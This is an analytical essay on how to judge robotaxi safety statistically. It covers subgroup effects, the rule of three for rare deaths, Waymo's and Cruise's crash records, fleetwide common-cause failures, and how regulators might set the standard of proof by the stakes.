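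Another remedy is an interaction test, which checks whether the effect differs between groups by more than chance would explain. It guards against the common mistake of concluding that a treatment fails in a smaller group because the benefit was significant only in the larger one. The smaller group may just have too few people to show a significant benefit.

An interaction test isn't enough if someone picked the groups by looking at the results. In ISIS-2, the contrast between Gemini or Libra and the other star signs passes easily, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so the chance that some pair would look this odd is up to about one in ten, even before counting groups of three or more signs.

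Partial pooling is useful when a group is too small to judge alone. It combines the group's own result with the average for all groups and gives the group's result more weight when it rests on more data. On a logarithmic scale,

estimate = *w* × group's result + (1 − *w*) × overall result

where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²). Here *τ* is how much the true effects typically vary between groups, and *σ* is the standard error of the group's own result.

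The IIHS cyclist ratio of 1.19 is based on 3 crashes, so *σ* is about 0.58. If the true ratios for most road users lie within a factor of about 1.65 of the overall ratio of 0.32, then *τ* is 0.5, *w* is 0.43, and the combined estimate is 0.56, with a range of roughly 0.27 to 1.2. A reader with only the IIHS data should therefore guess, without being sure, that Waymo's cars are somewhat safer for cyclists than human drivers are. This estimate depends on the assumed value of *τ*. A reader with a specific reason to think the cars have trouble with bicycles should use a larger *τ*, which gives more weight to the cyclists' own result.

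All these methods can also miss a group that fares worse. An interaction test needs far more data than a test of the overall effect, so a result of "no significant difference" is often weak evidence that the groups fare equally. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to help detect some differences. For a group involved in 1% of injury crashes, the benchmark predicts about 10 such crashes over 271 million miles. If the cars had doubled that group's risk, there would be about 20, which would probably be noticeable. But this works only if the crash reports record who belongs to the group. For a group involved in 0.1% of injury crashes, doubling the risk would raise the expected number from about 1 to 2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

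### Whether a safer system may shift risk onto other people

Koopman and Widen ask the reader to imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. With 40,000 deaths a year, 7,000 of them pedestrians (roughly the US proportion), the total would fall to 20,000. Pedestrian deaths would rise to 14,000, and all other deaths would fall from 33,000 to 6,000.

Koopman and Widen define safety as satisfying a set of constraints, of which low total harm is only one. Others could cap the risk that particular groups face or require the car to obey traffic law. For example, they expect that people would regard a car that rolls through stop signs when the intersection looks clear as an unreasonable risk, even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. Pedestrians in the imagined case also have a strong complaint, because they would die while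 people in cars benefited.

Someone who cares about the total can reply that rejecting the system would let 27,000 other people die to spare 7,000 pedestrians. The 27,000 have as strong a claim to live. The present distribution of risk is also unfair, since human drivers already endanger pedestrians for their own convenience. And a rule that no group may ever be made worse off would forbid many good safety measures. American airbags of the 1990s saved thousands of people, but they killed more than a hundred children, who were too small or sat too close.

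The airbags also show that a system with a favorable total can still be made safer for the people it harms. Regulators kept airbags, allowed manufacturers to make them inflate less forcefully, and told parents to put children in the back seat. Most of the benefit remained, and most of the child deaths stopped. An argument from totals is strongest when the only choices are to accept the system as it is or reject it, which is rarely the case. Such an argument also suits a company whose paying customers are the people who benefit.

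A third view is that we should judge a policy by each person's total risk, across all their roles, before anyone knows who will be hurt. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a version of it in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, a policy that will end badly for a few unknown people can still be justified to each of them if it was a good gamble for each of them beforehand.

In the imagined case, suppose someone's yearly chance of dying on the road is 10 in 100,000 as a car occupant and 2 in 100,000 as a pedestrian. The system cuts the first figure to about 1.8 and raises the second to 4, so the total drops from 12 to 5.8. This person has reason to welcome the system, even though their risk as a pedestrian rises. But the risk to someone who never rides in a car doubles from 2 to 4, and pointing out that others are safer does not answer that person's objection.

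The weakness of this view is that a person's prior risk depends on what has been found out about them. If nobody records which victims never ride in cars, everyone seems to face the same favorable average risk. A company could then improve its moral position by collecting less data. The view therefore works only alongside a duty to look for the people who are made worse off.

With that condition, it is the most useful of the three for an official because it distinguishes a situation that has become more dangerous from a person who is worse off. A child in Austin may face a new danger when a robotaxi passes the school bus, but also walks and cycles on streets where the cars appear to injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. The child's total risk has probably fallen. That is less certain for a freeway worker, who spends whole shifts where the cars have repeatedly made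 errors.

Even if the child is safer overall, we need not accept the danger at the bus if it can be removed with little loss. Austin's school district cited 19 incidents when it asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, according to an email to the company from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office. Suppose a service that drives 10 million miles a year stopped for three hours on each of 180 school days. It would lose about 6% of its miles. Based on Waymo's figures for Austin, that would mean one or two more injury crashes a year and one more serious crash every ten years. Those hours are busier than average, so the increase might be twice as large.

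That could be justified if it protected children at bus stops. But people would drive many of the missing trips themselves, and human drivers pass stopped school buses too. The request makes children safer only if Waymo's cars pass more stopped buses per mile than the drivers who would replace them. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop. The district could start to find out whether Waymo's cars do worse by using such images from its other buses and Waymo's mileage at those hours.

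## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the average

A danger to schoolchildren or road workers can last for months without adding one injury to the crash data. Deaths are so rare that a similar problem arises even for road users as a whole. In the four urban areas that IIHS studied, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles, and Waymo had none.

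### What a record of zero can show

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per million miles. The number of them in *n* million miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−*r* × *n*)

With *r* = 0.022 and *n* = 50, this gives e^(−1.1) = 0.33. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same clean record, so the record is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

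The same formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after zero events. Setting the chance of seeing none at 5% gives *r* × *n* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* trials without an event is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. For Waymo's 50 million miles, the bound is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate. The bound would fall to the human rate after about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The rule works for any kind of trial, so 10,000 harmless answers from a language model are still consistent with a rate of one dangerous answer in every 3,300.

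Common harms take far less driving to measure than rare ones. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, reports that a driverless car would need to travel 725,000 miles without any crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than people do. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would need 300 million miles without one. These figures use 4.6 in place of the 3 in the rule of three because the confidence level is 99%. The distance for fatal crashes is about 400 times longer because human drivers have about 400 crashes of all kinds for each fatal one.

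The best-known version is RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock. It took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show three things with 95% confidence:

- that their death rate is no higher than the human one: 275 million miles without a death
- what their death rate is, to within 20%, if it is close to the human one: 8.8 billion miles
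- that their death rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower: 11 billion miles, for an 80% chance of success

RAND's "Driving to Safety" estimated how long a test fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need to measure its fatality rate with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 12.5 years, provided the fleet had no fatal crashes. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 400 years, and showing that it is 20% lower than the human rate would take about 500. The report concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

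RAND's 275 million miles is about twice the 136 million above, mainly because RAND counted deaths and IIHS counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Piper pointed out the same mismatch in Zipper's figures. RAND's largest mileage estimates also apply only to small improvements. If robotaxis are involved in 80% fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, about 290 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing some improvement over the IIHS rate. At its March pace, Waymo would drive that far in under a year and a half.

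### The fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths. It counts them together with serious injuries, partly so that a system that killed people but seldom injured them would not look safe. Public accounts still allow a rough comparison. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's review of federal files and police statements, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars through August 2026.

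The first crash was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. A Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, according to the incident tracker humanoidliability.pages.dev. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo car that had slowed to 8 mph to turn right, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. In Dallas on August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car. Waymo says its car had slowed to about 5 mph at contact. EVwire reports that the car had begun slowing from 24 mph when it detected the pedestrian about 150 feet ahead, and that police found nobody at fault.

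Two of these crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles through June. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements over that distance. The rate ratio is 0.33, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.2. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of having two or fewer fatal involvements.

Each new fatal crash increases the mileage needed. The table extends the rule of three to records that include some fatal crashes.

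| Fatal involvements so far | Miles needed to be 95% confident of beating the IIHS human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |
| 4 | 415 million |

At the end of June, Waymo was about 15 million miles short of the mark for two deaths. The Dallas death moved the mark to 352 million miles, which the fleet would have reached around mid-November at 4 million miles a week. On November 16, a speeding car hit one of two stopped Waymo cars in Phoenix, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The speeding car's driver was reportedly in critical condition. If the driver died, the mark is now 415 million miles.

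The human rate in this comparison may also be too high. About 20% of the human crash involvements in the IIHS data were on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where crashes are deadlier, and none of Waymo's were. If people driving on Waymo's streets were involved in fatal crashes at half the IIHS rate, we would expect three such involvements over the same distance, and two would be unremarkable. The direct evidence on deaths therefore favors Waymo but doesn't settle the matter.

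In all three accounts, someone else's driving set off the crash. The benchmark includes human drivers whom somebody else hit, so it would be unfair to exclude such crashes from only the robotaxi count, which would reduce it to zero. Both counts could exclude them, but choosing that test after seeing the three crashes makes a favorable result less convincing. Reyes also stresses that nobody has established the cause of any of the three deaths.

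### Inferring deaths from injuries

Waymo has far more data on injuries, so most advocates use injuries to estimate the effect on deaths. That inference depends on a second factor:

rate ratio for deaths = rate ratio for injuries × (deaths per injury with robotaxis / deaths per injury with human drivers)

If injury crashes are equally likely to be fatal for Waymo and for human drivers, the factor in parentheses is 1 and the rate ratio for fatal crashes equals the one for injury crashes. Waymo's rate ratio for injury crashes is 0.18, so its injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers for its cars to be as deadly.

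Nothing in Waymo's record suggests a difference that large. Two of its roughly 180 injury crashes were fatal, or 1.1%. For human drivers in the IIHS data, the share was 1.5%, or about 1.0% after adding unreported injury crashes. But with only two fatal crashes, Waymo's true share could be as high as 4%.

The true reduction in fatal involvements is probably smaller than the 95% reduction in serious crashes. By Waymo's definition, the two fatal crashes should be among the roughly three serious crashes behind the 95% figure, provided Waymo had obtained the police reports. That would make two in three of its serious crashes fatal, compared with about one in ten for human drivers. If the cars had cut fatal involvements by 95%, we would expect 0.3 of them by the end of June, with only about a 4% chance of two or more. A reduction of 82%, as for injury crashes, fits the record well.

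Axios quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." The claim matches the figure for serious crashes, but it may not hold for deaths.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a robotaxi can avoid its own mistakes but not always other people's. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* looked at 45 of Waymo's more serious crashes from a six-month period. In 24 of them the Waymo car wasn't moving, and in another 7 someone rear-ended it. As a fleet eliminates the crashes it would have started, other drivers cause a growing share of those that remain, and some of those drivers are going 95 mph. Those crashes may be fatal more often than the ones the fleet prevented.

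The factor could also change when the cars start driving somewhere new. On city streets, a mistake at 25 mph often causes a bruise or a dented door, but hitting a road worker at freeway speed would probably kill them. California banned Waymo from its freeways before any such death, and it couldn't have determined how great the danger was from injury rates on city streets.

Chen and Shladover describe Waymo's attempt to study deaths more directly. The company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. By Waymo's account, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people now cause. It can't reveal deaths that only the software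 would cause, because human drivers started every crash in the study.

### Harms that arrive together

The rule of three treats each mile as an independent trial. That is roughly right for ordinary crashes, since a collision in Phoenix doesn't make one in Atlanta more likely. But that assumption fails when many cars share the same fault, a situation engineers call common-cause failure.

Waymo's construction-zone incidents in April and May are a mild example. Seven of the 13 happened on a single day, and the chance of that would have been less than one in 100,000 if the incidents had been spread independently over the 38 days. The cars shared a weakness and met the same kind of road closure.

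Weather can also affect many cars in a city at once. According to a plaintiffs' law firm's press release on Business Wire, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 robotaxis, its entire fleet, for a defect that let them drive into floodwater, and less than two weeks later another car was stranded in a flood in Atlanta. A fleet could drive safely for a hundred dry days and then have most of its flood accidents in one afternoon.

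A cyberattack or a bad update could do far more damage. An attacker who gained control of the system that sends software to the cars might be able to make thousands of them accelerate at once. No such attack on a robotaxi fleet is publicly known. But miles driven without one are a poor measure of the risk, because a fleet that drives ten times as far in a year has still been through only one year of possible attacks. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. After about six years without a fleetwide disaster, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/6 per year, or one every two years. Few people think the risk is that high, but they have to base that view on something other than the driving record.

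Waymo's headline figure pools every software release the cars have used. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the miles by release would leave too little data. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the cars have performed so far, but much less so for judging a new release. If a release has driven for four weeks, or about 16 million miles, without a fatal crash, its own record rules out only fatal crash rates above 8.5 times the human rate. Most of the code is usually unchanged, so miles driven on older releases still provide some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on what the engineers changed.

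Two invented fleets show why the average can hide this kind of risk. Each drives a billion miles a year.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in unrelated crashes, on average | 10 | 5 |
| Yearly chance of a fleetwide failure | 0 | 1% |
| Deaths in a fleetwide failure | none | 500 |
| Long-run average deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths in a one-in-a-hundred bad year | about 18 | about 505 |

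Over ten years, Fleet A would have about 100 deaths. Fleet B has a 90% chance of avoiding a fleetwide failure in that time, in which case it would have about 50 deaths. An analyst comparing the two records would then conclude, with high statistical confidence, that Fleet B was twice as safe. The confidence interval would not reflect the risk of a fleetwide failure, because the usual formula assumes that crashes are independent.

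Someone who cares only about expected deaths and knows every number in the table should be indifferent between the fleets. In practice, nobody knows that the yearly chance of a fleetwide failure is 1%. If it is 2%, Fleet B averages 15 deaths a year, and if it is 0.5%, Fleet B averages 7.5. Ten years without a fleetwide failure would barely help distinguish these rates, because the chance of such a record is 82% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. There are also reasons to fear a year with 505 deaths more than its share of the average implies, since it would overwhelm hospitals and might end the use of a technology that saves lives in ordinary years.

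### When a few events cause most of the harm

Fleet B's losses have a heavy tail, which means that extreme events are common enough, or large enough, to make up much of the expected harm. The average of a sample of such losses is usually too low. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 accidents kill one person and the other kills 2,000. The true average is about 3 deaths per accident. A sample of 100 accidents has a 90% chance of including no large accident, and its average is then exactly 1, about a third of the true figure. Most of the other samples have an average of about 21, which is why the sample average is still correct on average over many samples.

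Many natural and financial losses come closer to a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*). A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. If the smallest event has size 1 and *α* is 1.1, the average size is 11, but half of all events are smaller than 2. The largest 1% of events cause about two-thirds of the total harm. In a typical sample of 100 events, the average is near 5, less than half the true value. When *α* is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep rising as more data come in.

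An ordinary car crash can kill only the people in or near a few vehicles, so the average number of deaths per crash stabilizes quickly as data accumulate. Robotaxis have a heavy tail of rare, very large harms because one fault can affect many cars at once, and the size of those harms depends on how many cars the fault can reach. The US now has fewer than 4,000 robotaxis, which limits the damage. In a fleet of a million, one fault could do far more harm even if each car drove exactly as well as today's, and the small fleet's record would not show that risk.

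### The limits of testing

Computer scientists worked on this problem in the early 1990s because of aircraft whose controls depend on software. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that if someone starts with no other knowledge and sees a system run for *t* hours without a failure, they should expect only about an even chance of another *t* hours without one.

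If every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving *s* more is *t*/(*t* + *s*), which is one half when *s* equals *t*. Even odds of surviving another billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, two would rarely fail together, provided their failures were independent. But experiments had found that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.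 Showing that the versions fail independently enough would take as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

Robotaxis have largely avoided this problem for ordinary crashes. People tolerate a far higher death rate on roads than in airliners, and a fleet's 200 million-plus miles a year are enough to measure a rate of one per 45 million miles. The problem is worse for fleetwide failures than it was for aircraft, because adding cars doesn't add independent trials. Three other kinds of evidence can help.

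In design analysis, engineers start from a possible disaster and work backward. They ask what would have to go wrong for every car to receive a dangerous command, then check whether any single fault, stolen password or dishonest employee could cause it. This can expose a danger that has never occurred, but the engineers may not think of everything, as the update that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses showed.

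Containment limits how much harm a failure can do, whatever its cause. If Fleet B's company sends each update to 2% of its cars first, and a fault appears there before the rest receive it, the fault would kill about 10 people instead of 500. That would lower the fleet's average from 10 deaths a year to about 5.1, even though nobody knows how likely the fault is. A company can also test containment, for example by sending a harmless faulty update and checking that it stops where it should. But trying an update on a few cars first doesn't protect against a fault that appears only when the first snow falls, or an attacker who waits until every car has the same software.

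Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the operating record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version asks for one judgment, such as how confident the engineers are that the design makes a disaster impossible, and assumes the worst about everything else. Let *c* be that confidence and *n* the number of updates so far without a disaster. If *q* is the chance of disaster per update in the case where the design is flawed, the chance at the next update is

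(1 − *c*) × *q* × (1 − *q*)^*n* / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*]

The analyst then uses the *q* that gives the highest chance of disaster. With 90% confidence and 100 safe updates, that *q* is about 1%. If *q* were much higher, a disaster would probably have happened already, and if it were much lower, the next update would be less likely to cause one. The chance of disaster at the next update is then at most about 1 in 2,500, whereas the rule of three alone gives an upper bound of 3 in 100.

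Raising the engineers' confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the result to about 1 in 27,000. Achieving the same reduction with a longer record would take over ten times as many safe updates, so for this kind of harm, better design evidence is often more useful. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied methods of this type to RAND's question about driverless cars. The answer depends on the engineers' 90%, and the company that supplies that figure also wants to deploy, but the method at least makes that dependence visible, so an outside reviewer knows which judgment to challenge.

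### What happened to Cruise's favorable number

In 2023, Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human drivers, comparing its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. It also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor and 74% fewer with a "meaningful risk" of injury. The study behind the human benchmark counted any impact at 5 mph or more as meeting that "meaningful risk" standard.

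On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. General Motors, its owner, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

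The dragging is very weak evidence about how often Cruise's cars crashed. Cruise's figures imply about 23 collisions in its first million miles, compared with the 65 expected under its benchmark. One more collision would change the reduction from 65% to 63%. For collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, one more would change the reduction only from 74% to about 66%. People were wrong to treat the dragging as proof that the cars crashed more than human drivers.

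There were better reasons to doubt the number, unrelated to the dragging. Chen and Shladover found that the human benchmark may have included some crashes twice, and that its makers had chosen the higher of two available rates for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues later judged 32 of Cruise's driverless crashes in the San Francisco area to be at least possibly reportable to police. With that many crashes, Cruise would have had to drive about 13 million driverless miles there to match the IIHS human rate, but it did not publish the mileage IIHS needed to check.

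The event revealed a specific defect. The software made the car pull over without determining whether someone was underneath it. Every car in the fleet had that software and would have done the same in that situation. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the first million miles had at most about a 10% chance of including one, so the favorable comparison could have been accurate without revealing the defect.

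Cruise's conduct after the crash gave more reason to doubt its earlier number than the crash did. Cruise had supplied the crash counts and mileage behind that number, so when federal regulators found that it had not fully reported its worst crash, outsiders had reason to give less weight to everything else it reported about itself.

The Dallas crash in 2026 began in nearly the same way, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo robotaxi. Police told FOX 4 that the robotaxi had already slowed and that it stopped after the contact (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). One good response doesn't prove that Waymo's cars would always remain stopped with a person underneath. A company can test that with dummies on a closed track, without waiting tens of millions of miles for the next such crash.

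## Setting the standard of proof by the stakes

Testing cannot make an official certain that a driverless service is safer than the driving it replaces, so the official has to act on a probability. How high that probability should be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly approving the service and how much from wrongly blocking it.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is net safer, meaning that deploying it would reduce total harm. Let *B* be the benefit of deploying it if it is net safer, and *H* the harm of deploying it if it is not. Both are in the same units, such as serious injuries, and *H* is smaller if officials can quickly undo a bad approval. If holding the system back counts as zero, the expected gain from deploying it is

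*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is positive when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

| Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

If a wrongful approval would be as bad as a wrongful delay, the system only has to be more likely than not to be safer. An official who insists on being 95% sure is treating a wrongful approval as 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay. That ratio may be right, but the official should be able to explain why.

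The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the same reasoning in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) for a person deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so *p* is 80%. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the skater should go, but if falling in were ten times as bad, 80% would not be enough.

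Lifting the six-month hold in the earlier example, on a robotaxi service of 10 million miles a year, would prevent about one serious crash if Waymo's cars are as safe as their record suggests. If they are five times as dangerous as human drivers, it would cause about four, so the official should be at least 80% sure that they are safer before lifting it. Waymo easily meets that standard on the streets it already uses. Over its 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and cars five times as dangerous would have had about 290, while Waymo's had about 3. A newcomer with half a million miles might not meet the standard, because even at five times the human rate, it would have a nearly 60% chance of having had no serious crash.

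The probability *p* has to reflect chance as well as doubts about how the company counted crashes, whether the benchmark was fair and whether the result will hold in new places. It therefore differs from the confidence level of a statistical interval, which allows only for chance.

The formula also assumes only two possible outcomes. When there are more, the expected effect is the sum of each gain or loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of preventing 10 injuries a year, a 15% chance of making no difference and a 5% chance of causing 200 more. It is very likely to be safer, but its expected effect is two additional injuries a year (0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −2).

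### When the possible harm is rare and severe

Suppose a system saves 100 lives a year in ordinary use but could fail in a way that kills 10,000 people at once. The yearly chance of failure at which it breaks even is

lives saved per year / lives lost in a failure = 100 / 10,000 = 1%

If the true yearly chance of failure is 2%, the system causes 100 more deaths a year than it prevents, on average. By the rule of three, excluding a 1% chance with 95% confidence from experience alone takes about 300 years without a failure. An official might instead ask only that the best estimate be below 1%. Someone who starts by treating every yearly chance as equally likely will estimate the chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without a failure, and that estimate falls to 1% after 98 years.

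Nobody can wait that long, so when the possible harm is severe enough, we need a different kind of evidence as well as more of it, such as evidence that the loss is limited. If the design confines any failure to 2% of the units, a failure kills 200 people instead of 10,000, and the break-even chance of failure rises from 1% to 50% a year. Five years without a failure would be enough to rule out a chance that high.

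Another kind of evidence comes from knowing how the disaster would happen. Suppose an attacker tries about once a year to take over the system and has to get past three safeguards. If engineers stage 30 attacks on each safeguard and all 90 fail, each one probably stops at least nine attacks in ten, and the three together would let through at most about one in 1,000. That holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If one stolen password opens all three, an attack's chance of success could be as high as one in ten, so engineers would spend most of their effort looking for such passwords.

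Waymo's fleet is in this position. Over the distance it would cover in a year at its March pace, human drivers would be involved in between four and five fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars avoid 82% of them, they prevent about four. If a fleetwide failure could kill 500 people, a yearly chance of about 0.8% would cancel out that benefit, counting only deaths. The public service is about six years old, and ruling out a chance that high from experience would take nearly 400 years without a failure.

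The comparison would be more favorable if it counted the roughly 40 serious crashes the fleet prevents each year, but the record would still be far too short. If faults show up while an update is on only 2% of the cars, a failure kills about 10 people and the break-even chance is 40% a year. An official who approves a large fleet therefore relies on containment as well as the crash data, and should ask for evidence that containment works.

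### When the worst loss is small

Demanding more proof can also do harm. Suppose a system would save 100 lives a year if it works and cause 20 deaths a year if it doesn't, with no possibility of anything worse. The threshold is 20/120, or 17%. If *p* is already 80% based on the evidence, waiting another year results in 76 more deaths on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20).

Even if the extra year of study revealed the truth perfectly, it would save only four lives a year afterward on average, because there is only a 20% chance that it would prevent 20 deaths a year. It would take 19 years for the lives saved to make up for those lost to the delay. They might never do so, because if the system were killing 20 more people a year, people would probably notice once it was in use, even without the study.

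Ordinary robotaxi crashes are like this, because each can hurt only a few people. An official judging their risk needs little more than a good estimate of the average.

Sometimes the official doesn't need a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie, but they exceed the cost at every point. The same reasoning applies to Waymo's injury crashes on the streets where it now operates, because even very large counting errors would leave the rate ratio between 0.18 and 0.71, a range entirely below 1.

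### Who should decide how much proof is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't leave such judgments to others. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey, who quotes Rudner, discusses a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if samples from both pass inspection and the batches are equally likely to be good, a manufacturer could reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

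Jeffrey agreed that the stakes should affect the decision but thought the scientist shouldn't be the one to weigh them. A doctor may want the vaccine for children while a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide. In the formula, scientists supply *p* and other people supply *H* and *B*. This approach suits robotaxis because Phoenix and a state with snowy freeways can use the same crash data to make different decisions.

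Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey admitted that this was a serious difficulty.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make many choices before they can calculate any probability, and that the consequences of error bear on those choices too. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumors each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on the doubtful slides and settled them by majority vote.

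A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as cancer risks needlessly strict regulation, while counting none risks leaving the public exposed. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading, which the paper industry had requested. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because at higher doses the liver damage was visible on the slides. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider the consequences of both errors. Wanting dioxin to be harmless would still be no reason to think that it is.

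IIHS faced the same kind of choice with the Waymo crashes it coded "maybe". It counted them, which lowers the reduction from 88% to 68% and makes sense if you think false reassurance is worse than a false alarm. A reader who knows both figures can apply different stakes, so Jeffrey's division of labor works when a study depends on a few big, disclosed choices, but less well when there are hundreds of small ones. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments.

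The company should not set *H* and *B*, because it profits from deployment and many of the people at risk, such as road workers, are not its customers. Elected officials and the regulators they appoint are better placed because they answer to both customers and non-customers. But they are biased toward delay, since the public will learn who was killed by a robotaxi they approved but can't identify the people who died because of a delay. One safeguard is to publish *H* and *B* before the results, so that nobody can adjust them to get the desired answer.

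Some people think that an injury caused by a machine is worse than the same injury caused by a human driver. Officials could allow for this by counting each robotaxi injury crash as two, which would raise Waymo's rate ratio from 0.18 to 0.36, still well below 1. They would have to count each crash as more than five to reverse the result.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, report that United Nations and European Union rules treat the risk from an automated vehicle as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competent and careful human driver. This defines "safe", but someone still has to decide how sure to be that a vehicle meets the definition. Nolte and colleagues also warn that rules written as if no risk were tolerable could keep the technology off the road entirely. In the formula, such a rule amounts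 to setting *B* at zero, which raises the threshold to 100%.

### Precaution and its critics

Many people would rather rely on a simpler rule, the precautionary principle, which tells officials to be cautious when in doubt. Its versions differ so much that it is hard to be for or against it in general. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the Rio Declaration of 1992 as an example of the weak version. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

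The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest version would ban any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

The weak version fits the threshold formula, because if a harm is severe and preventing it is cheap, one should act even when the harm is unlikely. Sunstein calls this a truism but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

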